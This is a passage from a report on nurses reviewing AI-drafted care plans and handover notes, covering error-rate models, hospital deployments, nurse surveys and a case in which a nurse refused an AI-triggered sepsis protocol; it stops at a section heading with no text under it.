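| Ten years' experience, high complexity | 88% | 74% |
| Ten years' experience, low complexity | 81% | 54% |

The reliance data come from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers, not nurses, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima took nine data points from these experiments, seven of them read by eye from published graphs. Reliance rose by only about two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the system's accuracy, so people followed a poor system nearly as often as a good one.

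The effects of experience and complexity are assumptions, since all the online workers counted as having no experience and all did the same moderately complex task. This weakens the comparison between the rows of the table. Tajima advises readers to pay more attention to the order of the thresholds than to their exact values, but the assumptions determine that order.

The main model also assumes that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. This is too pessimistic, since nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. When Tajima assumed instead that nurses would catch half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% in the hardest case fell from 78% to 52%. The result therefore depends heavily on how well nurses detect errors, which can't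 be determined from the speed-dating data.

The main model also assumes that nurses who ignore the AI are always right, which is too generous. Tajima tried another version in which these nurses make mistakes. Experienced nurses on simple tasks override the AI most often, and if their own judgment was right only 70% of the time, no level of AI accuracy could bring their errors below 10%.

A hospital would have trouble applying these thresholds to a drafting tool. Tajima's model uses one accuracy figure for one decision, but a care plan contains many decisions. If a draft has thirty statements and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole draft has only about a 55% chance of being right. Most of the errors would be trivial, so the hospital would need to decide which ones count before it could say how accurate the tool was. Tajima's estimate that general-purpose models are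 right 50% to 70% of the time on complex clinical tasks is also dated, because it rests on tests published in 2024.

### When a reviewed draft beats an unaided plan

A slightly different formula fits care plans better, because it separates the errors that reviewers catch from those they introduce. Suppose a share *p* of drafts has a serious error. Reviewers catch and correct a share *d* of those, and they spoil a share *s* of the sound drafts, for instance by deleting a necessary precaution. Then:

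final error rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 200 of 1,000 drafts (20%) have a serious error. If nurses catch half of these, 100 faulty plans remain. If they also introduce errors into 2% of the 800 sound drafts, that adds 16 more, so the final error rate is 116 in 1,000, or 11.6%.

Whether that is good depends on how often nurses make serious errors when they plan without AI. Call this rate *u*. If *u* is 15%, the reviewed drafts are safer. If it is 10%, the nurses would have done better on their own. Setting the final error rate equal to *u* and solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

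break-even *p* = (*u* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *d* − *s*)

With *u* at 10%, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.48, or about 17%. If fewer than 17% of drafts had serious errors and nurses still caught half of them, using the drafts would leave patients better off. If the tool still made serious errors in 20% of drafts, nurses would have to catch at least 58% of them.

In the next table, *u* stays at 10% and the reviewers vary. The detection rate in the second row comes from the physicians in Biro's study, and both rates in the third row come from Choudhury and colleagues. The other figures are invented.

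| Reviewers | Final error rate if 20% of drafts are faulty | Final error rate if 5% are faulty | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch half, spoil 2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 17% |
| Catch a third, spoil 2% | 14.9% | 5.2% | 12% |
| Catch half, spoil 16.5% | 23.2% | 18.2% | None |
| Catch 80%, spoil 2% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 44% |

In the third row, even perfect drafts would lead to worse plans than nurses write alone, because reviewers would spoil one in six. This is probably far too pessimistic for care plans, because a nurse who rejects a sound draft may replace it with another sound plan, whereas a participant who rejected a correct diagnosis was wrong. Still, failing to use good advice can lead to worse decisions. Sánchez cites a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians who could consult it scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%.

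In the second row, 5% of drafts are faulty, so using them unread would give an error rate of 5%, but reviewing them raises it to 5.2%. Review reduces errors only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*, that is, if reviewers fix more plans than they spoil. If they spoil 2% of sound drafts, they have to catch more than 38% of faulty ones. That threshold rises as drafts improve, because there are fewer errors to find and more sound plans to spoil.

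This is a reason to check the patient or the record before changing a line that merely looks odd. It doesn't justify skipping the review, because the nurse remains accountable for the plan, the 2% is a guess, and the formula gives a missed seizure risk the same weight as any other serious error.

The formula also treats its quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. Biro and colleagues suggested that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, *d* will fall as a tool improves. Suppose an upgrade cuts faulty drafts from 20% to 5%, and nurses become less vigilant and catch 10% of errors instead of 50%. The final error rate would still drop from 11.6% to 6.4%, but only because the tool improved. Review would slightly raise the error rate, from 5% in the drafts to 6.4% in the final plans.

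Omissions are probably harder to catch than invented facts, so a single value of *d* can also hide a serious weakness. The value of *u* is no better known, although it determines whether a drafting tool is an improvement.

### The experiment that is missing

A targeted search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no experiment in which researchers planted errors in nursing care plans and counted how many of them nurses caught, though one may exist elsewhere. Without one, any figure for how many errors nurses catch in AI-drafted care plans is a guess based on other tasks.

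An experiment on how nurses check AI-drafted care plans would need some error-free drafts, to show how often nurses make a correct plan worse, and a group of nurses who plan the same cases without AI. The flawed drafts would need to include omissions as well as false statements. Nurses should also be able to question a patient, perhaps played by an actor, because some errors can't be found by reading.

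The hardest part would be making errors as rare as they are in practice. Choudhury and colleagues made more than half of their recommendations wrong, and Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts. Frequent errors give researchers plenty of data but may keep participants more alert than they would be at work. If one draft in 20 were faulty and each nurse reviewed 20, a study of 100 nurses would produce 100 chances to catch an error. That would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within about ten percentage points, but not to compare detection rates across the seven kinds of error.

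## What has been observed where AI drafting tools are in use

Nurses in Taiwan and the United States already use AI to draft handover notes and care plan notes for real patients, and some hospitals have published how long the notes take. A nurse usually has to review the draft before it enters the record, but hospitals have reported very little about what nurses find.

### Handover notes in Taiwan

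The most detailed figures come from Taipei Medical University, which built Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro into the nursing record system of its three hospitals in October 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A nurse selects a patient, and the system collects lab results, radiology reports, wound records and other data, then sends each kind to the model with its own instructions. The nurse reviews the model's draft, changes it if necessary and clicks "Confirm".

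Most of the draft is a summary, but the "recommendations" field resembles a care plan. It used to be blank, and Gemini now fills it with priority interventions, monitoring and preventive measures. The developers told the model to use only the data supplied and to infer nothing, which is hard to reconcile with asking for recommendations. Fall precautions for Mr. Hernandez, for example, would not appear in a lab report, so the model would have to infer them. The recommendations therefore need the most nursing judgment, but the published edit counts cover whole documents and don't show how often nurses changed this field.

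From October to December 2024, nurses edited about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts before confirming them. Chen and colleagues didn't classify the edits, so the figure combines corrected errors, added details and changes of wording. It also doesn't show how carefully nurses read the other 27%. Physicians in Biro's study sometimes reworded a faulty message but left the error in, so a nurse may edit a draft without checking it properly.

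The editing rates also changed in ways that are hard to explain. At Wan Fang, one of the hospitals, nurses edited 80% of night-shift drafts in October but 60% in November, while the day-shift share rose from 51% to 62%. At Shuang Ho, another of the hospitals, each of the three shifts has the same number of edited drafts in both months, although the total number of drafts changed. The repeated numbers are almost certainly a copying mistake, so the 73% is approximate.

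When the developers tested Gemini by asking it to organize vital signs, it sometimes supplied an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. They tightened the instructions and required nurses to review every draft, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so the system now displays vital signs straight from the record. This seems the right decision, because copying a number from a database doesn't need a language model, and nurses shouldn't have to look for errors that the hospital can prevent.

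Chi Mei Medical Center, also in Taiwan, introduced a ChatGPT-based tool called "A+ Nurse" in an intensive care unit and a general ward. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare Efficiency*, report that it cut documentation time from 15 minutes per patient to about five, and that nurses review and finalize every draft. The two-page paper doesn't state how many nurses took part, how the time was measured or how often nurses changed the drafts. If the times were estimates, they could be quite inaccurate. Senior nurses in Taipei thought a handover note took about five minutes to write by hand, but the average time in the computer logs was between 3.5 and 4.3 minutes.

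### Care plan notes in the electronic record

Some electronic health record systems now use AI to draft care plan notes for nurses. Epic, a major American supplier of these systems, listed the notes among its AI features, along with visit notes and discharge summaries (Epic, 2025). Mercy, a large American health system, tested the care plan notes on one ward in August 2024 and extended them to more than 40 hospitals in January 2025.

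*Beyond the Note* (Denison, 2026), a presentation by one of Mercy's directors, describes the steps. At the start of a shift, the nurse selects up to five goals from the patient's care plan. Near the end, the nurse gets an AI draft describing the patient's progress toward those goals, with citations to the record. The nurse reviews, edits and signs it, and the system files nothing automatically.

The AI therefore drafts the evaluation step, while the nurse still chooses the goals. This avoids some of the errors a full draft plan could contain, but the nurse's choice of goals affects what the note covers. If Mr. Hernandez's nurse selected goals about fluid and oxygen but none about falls, the note might not mention that he was unsteady on his way to the toilet.

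Mercy reports that nurses used 93% of the generated notes. It collected about 3,000 ratings, of which 16% were negative. Neither figure measures edits, so a nurse may have signed a "used" note unchanged or largely rewritten it. In their comments, nurses asked for the start and stop times of continuous medications and for labels on drugs that other units had given, both of which a nurse taking over a patient could need.

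One Mercy nurse liked no longer having to remember everything from the day, but not remembering makes the draft harder to check. A nurse who doesn't remember the shift can compare the draft only with the record it came from. The citations help trace a statement to its source, but they can't reveal something that nobody charted.

According to Epic, the drafts draw on earlier notes, so an error could also pass from one shift to the next. If a nurse signs a note that wrongly describes Mr. Hernandez's lungs as clear, the next draft could repeat the statement and cite the signed note as evidence. The next nurse would have to listen to his lungs to discover the mistake.

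Families may also catch some errors. A daughter might know that her father fell last month, for example, even if the hospital doesn't. At WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, nurses share AI-assisted notes with patients and their relatives, according to Epic's *Nurses Save Time and Keep Families Connected Using AI*. Epic doesn't report whether any relative has corrected a note.

A newer Epic tool comes closer to drafting the plan itself. In July, Pennic (2026) reported in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* that nurses at the Miami Beach hospital could use the tool to turn bedside conversations into draft care plans. A clinician must approve the text before it enters the record.

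Nurses using ambient AI at Mount Sinai Medical Center describe their findings aloud while they examine the patient, according to TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI*. They started with head-to-toe assessments. The nurse assesses the patient before seeing any AI text, which is an advantage over drafting from the chart. Patients also hear the findings and have begun to ask about them. The hospital doesn't yet have documentation figures for nurses, so it isn't clear how much of the AI's text they correct.

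### Summaries that nurses receive

Nurses also have to judge AI text that reaches them from other staff. At Children's Health in Dallas, surgeons use an AI tool to summarize their notes for the intensive care nurses who take over after surgery. A team of nurses there evaluated 117 summaries, comparing the AI versions with the surgeons' own. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reported the results from a nursing conference.

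The nurses rated the AI summaries higher on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness, usefulness and internal consistency. But the summaries were "not always accurate or up-to-date". Hagland gives no count or examples of the errors, so readers can't tell whether they were trivial or could have harmed a child. Hagland also doesn't say whether surgeons check each summary before the nurses receive it.

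Lindsey Patto, one of the nurses who led the project, said that the AI replaced abbreviations with plain English, but that its wording could make a nurse wonder whether it was what the surgeon meant. A nurse who wasn't in the operating room can judge whether a summary is clear, but often has to ask the surgeon to confirm that it is accurate, including when using it to build a care plan.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report from the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, gives a less favorable picture of AI in hospitals. It opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She tries to make sense of AI chart summaries and AI-generated orders for one patient, looks for errors and suggests corrections. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without any guidance on who is responsible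 for an error.

El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a report by Wells and Park based on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticized hospitals' use of AI. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't determine how common the nurses' experiences are. Their report can still identify problems that a hospital's own figures wouldn't show, such as nurses not knowing who is accountable for an error.

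The nurses also said that AI scheduling software at HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, had left one intensive care shift badly short of staff. HCA says that its nursing managers can change the schedules. If the nurses are right, the scheduling software could leave them with less time to check what other AI tools produce.

### Care plans in English social care

Care providers in England also use AI-assisted care plans outside hospitals, sometimes with no registered nurse involved. A University of Oxford pilot study found in 2024 that some were using public chatbots to create the plans. A care home that doesn't provide nursing may employ no nurses, and its plans mainly cover daily support such as washing, meals and help with medication. When no nurse is involved, the nursing regulator has no authority over the person who accepts the draft, but the provider must still meet the Care Quality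 Commission's requirements.

Informal use of AI was still going on in August 2026, according to *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a report for the Social Care Institute for Excellence. Lacey drew on discussions with four technology suppliers, two partner organizations and 54 people at a session for local councils. The report isn't formal research and doesn't estimate how many providers use AI or how often AI-generated text is wrong. Participants thought that banning AI might lead more staff to use it without supervision.

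They widely supported keeping a "human in the loop", but asked what meaningful review would look like in a busy service. They also worried about tools that interpret a conversation as well as transcribe it, because a reader may not be able to tell what the person said from what the AI inferred. For example, a man might tell his carer that he isn't hungry, and the draft might attribute this to low mood. If the carer signs it, a visiting nurse could later assume the carer had observed low mood, and overlook a physical cause.

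### Systems that take several steps

Agentic AI is software that pursues a goal through several steps, adjusting each step to what it has found so far. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 28 reports, most of them from 2026. Thirteen met all the criteria for agentic behavior, which also included using outside tools or handing work over when circumstances required it. Only two of the 13 tested nurses and AI working together with real patients. Neither system drafted care plans, and the two had quite different arrangements for review.

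One system telephoned patients before a medical procedure, gave them approved instructions and recorded their answers. A registered nurse had to review and sign off each of the 1,606 calls. The researchers estimated this took 8.9 minutes of nursing time per call, compared with the 20 minutes nurses said they usually spent. But they excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more between signed reports, and did not compare the system with a group receiving ordinary calls at the same time.

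In the other system, outpatients mostly spoke to a chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software flagged its own response as uncertain. It failed to flag six of 40 responses that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. A care planning tool could similarly highlight the lines it rated least certain. That might help a nurse decide where to start, but a nurse who read only those lines would miss errors in the lines rated more certain.

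El Arab and colleagues found no study that tested accountability arrangements, how people responded to AI errors, or how they put things right for patients.

### Time saved and time spent checking

An AI draft saves time on typing but adds time for checking. A hospital needs to know both amounts, but most publish only one. The table compares what the hospitals measured and includes a study of emergency physicians who used an AI scribe.

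| Tool | What the time covers | Separate time for checking | Count of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei handover notes | From selecting the patient to confirming the note | Reported, but probably not measured | Yes, but not by type |
| Chi Mei's "A+ Nurse" | Documentation per patient, method not stated | No | No |
| Epic notes at Mercy | Completing a note | No | No, only use and ratings |
| Emergency physicians' AI scribe | Estimated typing and reading | Estimated from the number of words | Yes, words added and deleted |

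The average time per handover in Taipei, including the nurse's review, fell from between 3.5 and 4.3 minutes to between 1.2 and 2.5 minutes. After statistical adjustment, the reduction was about 63 seconds. The researchers also report separate times for drafting and reviewing, but drafting takes up 13% of the total at every hospital, on every shift and in every month. Separately timed activities would be unlikely to keep such a constant ratio, so the researchers probably split the total by a fixed formula. If so, the study doesn't show how long nurses spent checking.

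At Mercy, the time per note fell from 3.5 minutes to about 32 seconds, according to Epic. Denison gives 45 seconds for an AI note. Epic puts the average saving across all organizations using the feature at only about one minute per note, so a hospital that planned its staffing around Mercy's result could overestimate its own saving about threefold.

The 32 seconds also leave little time for checking. A nurse reading about 240 words a minute, the speed assumed in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, could read some 130 words in that time without opening any citations. Mercy's notes may be short, and a nurse who has just looked after the patient can recognize many errors from memory. But a time this low could equally mean that some nurses sign without reading to the end, and faster signing makes the tool look better.

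In the scribe study, physicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none. They were mostly supplying what the draft lacked, although this doesn't prove that everything they left in was correct. Counting added and deleted words in nurses' notes would be more useful than Taipei's percentages, which don't separate the two.

Even the better-documented time savings are small for each nurse. Nurses in Taipei write handovers for five to seven patients a shift, so saving 63 seconds on each adds up to about five to seven minutes. Epic reports that some nurses save eight to ten minutes per 12-hour shift. One extra minute of checking per patient would use up nearly all of the Taipei saving. In an August survey of 202 American nurses, 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*.

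Using AI can also shift time from one step of care to another. El Arab and colleagues describe a trial in which an AI system interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Consultation time fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, but patients first spent 3.51 minutes with the AI and the specialists had to read its report, and the trial didn't measure the total time.

### What a comparison group would add

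Observing a tool in use can show that nurses are willing to use it and can reveal faults. For example, a few cases were enough to show that Gemini could invent temperatures. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of any change the AI caused.

Taipei Medical University reorganized its handover form when it introduced the AI, so some of the time saving may come from the new form. It also had only one month of earlier logs for comparison. Mercy reported a 225% rise in notes completed fully and on time, but its nurses had also begun to get task reminders at the start and end of each shift. Those reminders might have raised completion without any AI.

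Neither hospital system published a comparison of errors in AI-assisted and ordinary notes, so their figures can't show whether the notes became more accurate or less.

Hospitals could get a comparison group fairly easily, because they often introduce these tools in stages. For several months, some wards at Mercy had AI notes while many did not. Reviewers could have checked a sample of signed notes from both groups against the charts and talked to the nurses who had cared for the patients. Taipei's system already stores the AI draft and the nurse's confirmed version of each handover, and the researchers plan to compare them to see what nurses changed.

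## What nurses say in surveys and interviews

A record system can log when a nurse confirms an AI draft, but not how the nurse decided it was right. So researchers have asked nurses how they check AI output and whether they feel able to reject it. Most of these studies cover AI at work in general, including alerts and chatbots, and few focus on care plans.

### The work of checking

In the August survey of 202 American nurses, 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output. After disagreeing with the output, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff, according to TechTarget. A nurse may therefore have to justify removing the three liters of fluid from Mr. Hernandez's draft, but not leaving them in.

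The survey comes from a commercial firm, Black Book Research, whose earlier *Nurses Week Report* (2026) lists software vendors and AI documentation companies among its intended readers. The sample is also small, at 202 nurses. Even a random sample of that size would give each percentage a margin of error of about seven points either way, and TechTarget doesn't explain how Black Book found the nurses.

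The nurses' answers covered many kinds of AI. About half used tools that turn speech into notes, but 66% used predictive alerts and 59% worked with staffing software, so the 55% can't be attributed to drafting tools. The answer "more time" also doesn't show how much more, or whether the tools saved a greater amount elsewhere. The survey's closest thing to a net figure is the 63% of nurses who said AI had added tasks without removing old ones.

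Interviews give a better idea of what the extra work is. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 34 nurses in China who had used AI at work for at least three months. It describes a "verification overload", in which nurses spend less effort writing and more checking. One nurse said that AI hadn't reduced nurses' responsibilities and had added the duty of watching it for malfunctions.

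*Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse who needed several rounds of instructions to get anything usable and found this "actually quite exhausting". Another nurse in the study was much happier with a hospital model that drafted handover notes. These drafts only needed a check, and the model had cut the documentation workload. The second nurse was checking notes about patients from the same shift, which may explain some of the difference.

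### How nurses say they check

Many nurses describe AI text as a starting point. In the 13 interview studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the most reassuring account comes from a neonatal nurse. When the AI flags possible respiratory distress, this nurse looks at the baby's color, muscle tone and response before changing any settings. Ontario's and Alberta's regulators ask for this kind of check against the patient, but it is easier to do for an alert about one problem than for a plan with thirty statements.

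Other nurses rely on what they already know. One of the nurses Zhang and colleagues interviewed reassesses the AI's conclusions if they contradict "my foundational knowledge". This would probably catch the three liters of fluid, which any nurse who knows heart failure would find strange, but it wouldn't catch last week's weight or the missing fall precautions, because neither contradicts anything the nurse knows.

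Relying on their own knowledge to check AI output is also harder for new nurses. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, interviewed all 16 nurses who had supervised a chatbot for patients with blood diseases at a hospital in Tianjin, China. The nurses read each conversation after it ended, corrected errors and added anything missing. One nurse with two years' experience felt they needed more professional knowledge to judge whether the answers were correct.

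Another nurse in Tianjin said that if nurses forgot to check afterwards, patients might be left with inaccurate information. This risk arises because the patient reads the answer before any nurse does. With care plans, a hospital can avoid this by requiring a nurse to review the draft before anyone acts on it.

None of these interviews shows how often nurses check AI outputs. The best available estimate comes from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 126 hospital physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists in Timișoara, Romania, conducted between January and March 2026. The 56 respondents who used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record.

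Of the 56 regular users, 36 (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. A user who had seen one bad draft in a thousand would count among the 36, so the figure doesn't measure how often drafts contain errors. People who check less find fewer errors, so more than 36 may have received a faulty draft.

Regular users who trusted the tools more tended to check the output less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). A nurse who checks less could find fewer mistakes and so come to trust the tool even more, but the survey can't show whether this happened. The correlation could also arise if some users trusted the tool more because their tasks were easy enough for it to do well. Regular users mostly used ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, and the results don't separate nurses from physicians.

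### Whether nurses feel able to override

Only 38% of the American nurses in the Black Book survey felt safe overriding AI. The way their employers use it may explain why, since 56% said that managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context, and 51% said that their employers use data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. A third were less willing to report a near miss, which is a problem for patients as well as nurses, because employers need those reports to discover when a tool keeps making the same mistake.

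Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) studied overriding in more detail in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*. They surveyed 239 nurses at the same hospital in Timișoara a year earlier, from January to March 2025. Of the nurses they approached, 88% took part. The hospital's AI tools scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for documentation. The nurses read eight scenarios, including one in which the AI flags a stable patient as high-risk, and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or change the AI's recommendation.

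A statistical program sorted the nurses into three groups using six measures of working life and wellbeing: alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and psychological safety. The researchers compared the groups' attitudes to AI only after the groups were formed, and named them accordingly. The group that tended to over-trust AI had 26.8% of the nurses, the group with balanced trust had 41.0% and the group that resisted AI had 32.2%.

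The "over-trusting" nurses were therefore the ones with the lightest burdens and the least inclination to override the AI. Nobody established that they trusted the AI more than it deserved, which would have required knowing how often its alerts were right. The 26.8% figure is not an estimate of how many nurses would accept a bad care plan.

Alert fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from seeing too many alerts, had the strongest link with the intention to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, override intention averaged 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even nurses with high alert fatigue leaned, on average, towards following the AI.

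Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, accounted for about a third of this link. Psychological safety, the belief that team members can question decisions and admit mistakes without being punished, seemed to weaken that part of the link. The estimate for that part was 0.142 where psychological safety was low and 0.041 where it was high.

Nurses who felt less safe to speak up were also more inclined to override the AI, which is the reverse of what the Black Book figures might suggest. Both results could hold if nurses who feel unsafe avoid challenging the AI openly but quietly dismiss its alerts. Clej and colleagues suggest that overriding may become reflexive or covert in teams where nurses feel unsafe speaking up, and 49% of the nurses in the Black Book survey admitted using workarounds to reduce alerts. With a care plan, a nurse might leave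 the AI's draft in the record but give different care at the bedside, which would mislead the next shift.

Clej and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they can't tell what caused what. Constant alerts may wear nurses down until they want to dismiss them. Or nurses who already distrust AI may find its alerts more tiring. Worse alerts or too few staff on some wards may also have caused both the fatigue and the wish to override. To separate these explanations, researchers could cut the number of alerts on some wards but not others and see whether overriding changed.

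The questions also overlap. On the alert fatigue scale, nurses report whether they dismiss alerts without fully reading them, and on the override scale, they report whether they would dismiss an alert. Some of the correlation may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. Fewer than one in five of the nurses had formal training on the tools, so some may have been expressing a general opinion of AI. The study also relied on what nurses said they would do, because the hospital had no override logs that the researchers could link to the answers.

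### Policies, training and supervisors

*Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) surveyed 1,136 American nurses through a commercial online panel in June and early July. Of these nurses, 65.3% had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT for work in the past year, and 46.5% said they used one for clinical tasks at least weekly.

These figures are approximate. Forty nurses reported weekly or daily clinical use after saying that they hadn't used AI for work in the past year. Carter attributes this to the two questions' different time frames, but more likely some nurses misread one of them. The online panel may also have attracted nurses who are comfortable with technology, and it had a higher proportion of managers and advanced practice nurses than the national workforce.

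Nurses with more supportive supervisors used AI more. Each extra point on a five-point scale of supervisor support was associated with 42% higher odds of having used AI for work and about double the odds of more frequent clinical use. AI use did not differ significantly between nurses who said their workplace had a policy and those who said it had none. But the 20.5% of nurses who didn't know whether there was a policy had 38% lower odds of using AI than those who said there wasn't one. Uncertainty may discourage nurses from using AI, or nurses who don't use AI may have had no reason to find out whether there is a policy.

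Half of the nurses (50.4%) had received formal training. Those who had no training and didn't want any were much less likely to use AI, probably as much because they lacked interest as because they lacked training. In a separate survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with AI at work said their employer hadn't trained them adequately, so attending a course may not be enough.

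Carter measured how much nurses used AI, not how well they checked its output. A supportive supervisor might encourage nurses to question a draft, or to use the tool to work faster, and either would produce the same survey result. Carter recommends that future surveys measure verification directly, and that hospitals consider training nurses to compare AI output with its source.

An organization's AI policy may also lack guidance on how to check AI output. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that, among clinicians who knew of their organization's AI policies, 51% knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools, 35% knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy of AI output, and 22% said that their organization had a policy dividing responsibilities between clinicians and AI. Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals,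 but the pattern is believable because listing approved tools is far easier than defining an adequate check. Respondents to the UK nursing regulator's survey also wanted clearer standards.

Nurses interviewed about accountability mostly expect it to fall on them. All 16 nurses interviewed in Tianjin said that nurses remained responsible for the quality of patient education. An oncology nurse quoted in a review by Wang and colleagues said, "If the responsibility falls entirely on the nurses, they may not use it." Concerns about unclear responsibility appeared in six of the review's 13 studies. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this finding because the data were thin.

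### AI and missed care

AI that helps nurses plan might reduce missed care, which is care that a patient needed but that nurses left out, delayed or only partly completed. For *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses at six hospitals in Egypt and interviewed 14. Twelve of the 14 thought that AI or other digital tools could help reduce missed care, for example by giving early alerts or saving time on routine work.

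The survey doesn't confirm this. Every nurse in it had some experience of AI, so they couldn't be compared with nurses who had none. Nurses who hadn't received training or support in using AI reported slightly less missed care than those who had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nurses with a bachelor's degree reported less missed care, and nurses with more years of experience reported more. The more experienced nurses may have had sicker patients or been better at noticing what they had missed.

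Alanazi and colleagues also asked whether nurses tended to make decisions by intuition or by analysis. More intuitive nurses reported slightly less missed care, but this link was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A summary table shows a strong and significant link, which contradicts the main analysis and may be left over from before the researchers corrected their data.

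Some of the tools nurses praised weren't AI. One nurse credited an intelligent pump with stopping a wrong dose, but ordinary pumps with fixed limits can do that. If nurses can't always tell which of their tools use AI, surveys that ask about "AI" in general will collect opinions about different kinds of tools.

### What nurses say and what they do

One of the Egyptian nurses, who still relied on experience, said of AI, "It helps, not decides." A nurse in the study by Zhang and colleagues called it a textual assistant, useful for reference and support and "nothing more". Nurses may sincerely mean this and still be swayed, as many participants were in the experiments with wrong AI advice. A nurse who reads an AI draft before planning cannot know what they would have planned without it.

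Some nurses have noticed the effect in themselves. Another nurse interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said, "I unconsciously default to AI for task completion, bypassing independent thinking." A nurse manager in the study by Jia and colleagues used to read research articles line by line, but now often uploads them to an AI tool instead. These admissions deserve some weight because they are unflattering, but a few quotations can't show how common the habit is.

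Worrying about errors doesn't guarantee checking either. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, accuracy was American nurses' most common concern about AI. In Timișoara, regular users were almost as likely as other staff to be concerned about factual errors (73.2% versus 77.1%), but they left nearly a third of outputs without a line-by-line check.

The interview studies also lean towards people who like AI. Jia and colleagues accepted only participants who used it at least three times a week. In Tianjin, the interviewer had helped coordinate the trial of the chatbot. Wang and colleagues, who analyzed the 13 studies, were clinical nurses who used generative AI daily and viewed it positively. They acknowledge that this may have led them to examine negative experiences too little.

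Hospitals could ask nurses what share of drafts they check in full, then compare the answers with records of how long each draft was open, whether the nurse opened the sources and what the nurse changed. A large gap would show that the survey answers were too optimistic. A small gap would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the time a draft is open is an imperfect measure of checking. A nurse may leave a draft open for five minutes while answering a call bell, and a nurse who has just listened to a patient's lungs may need only a few seconds to see that the draft describes them incorrectly.

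## A case in which a nurse refused an AI-triggered protocol

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to give a patient the intravenous fluids that a hospital protocol called for after an AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, tells the story largely from his side. Hart had to decide whether a standard recommendation suited this patient, as a nurse reviewing a drafted care plan does, although nobody had drafted one for her.

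### In the emergency department

A few years ago, Hart was helping out in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson. He was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who coordinates the shift, told him to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start fluids, as the protocol required.

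When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. The tube connects a patient to a machine that cleans the blood when the kidneys can't. He warned that her body might not cope with a rapid infusion and that the fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

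A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that they couldn't comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". The statement doesn't confirm or dispute Hart's account, or explain what a nurse should do when a senior colleague treats an alert as an instruction.

Hart had described what seems to be the same event a year earlier. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and does not mention dopamine. The patient may have received both. But if she did get fluids slowly, Hart disagreed with the protocol more about how much to give and how fast than about whether to give any.

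### Why fluids can help or harm

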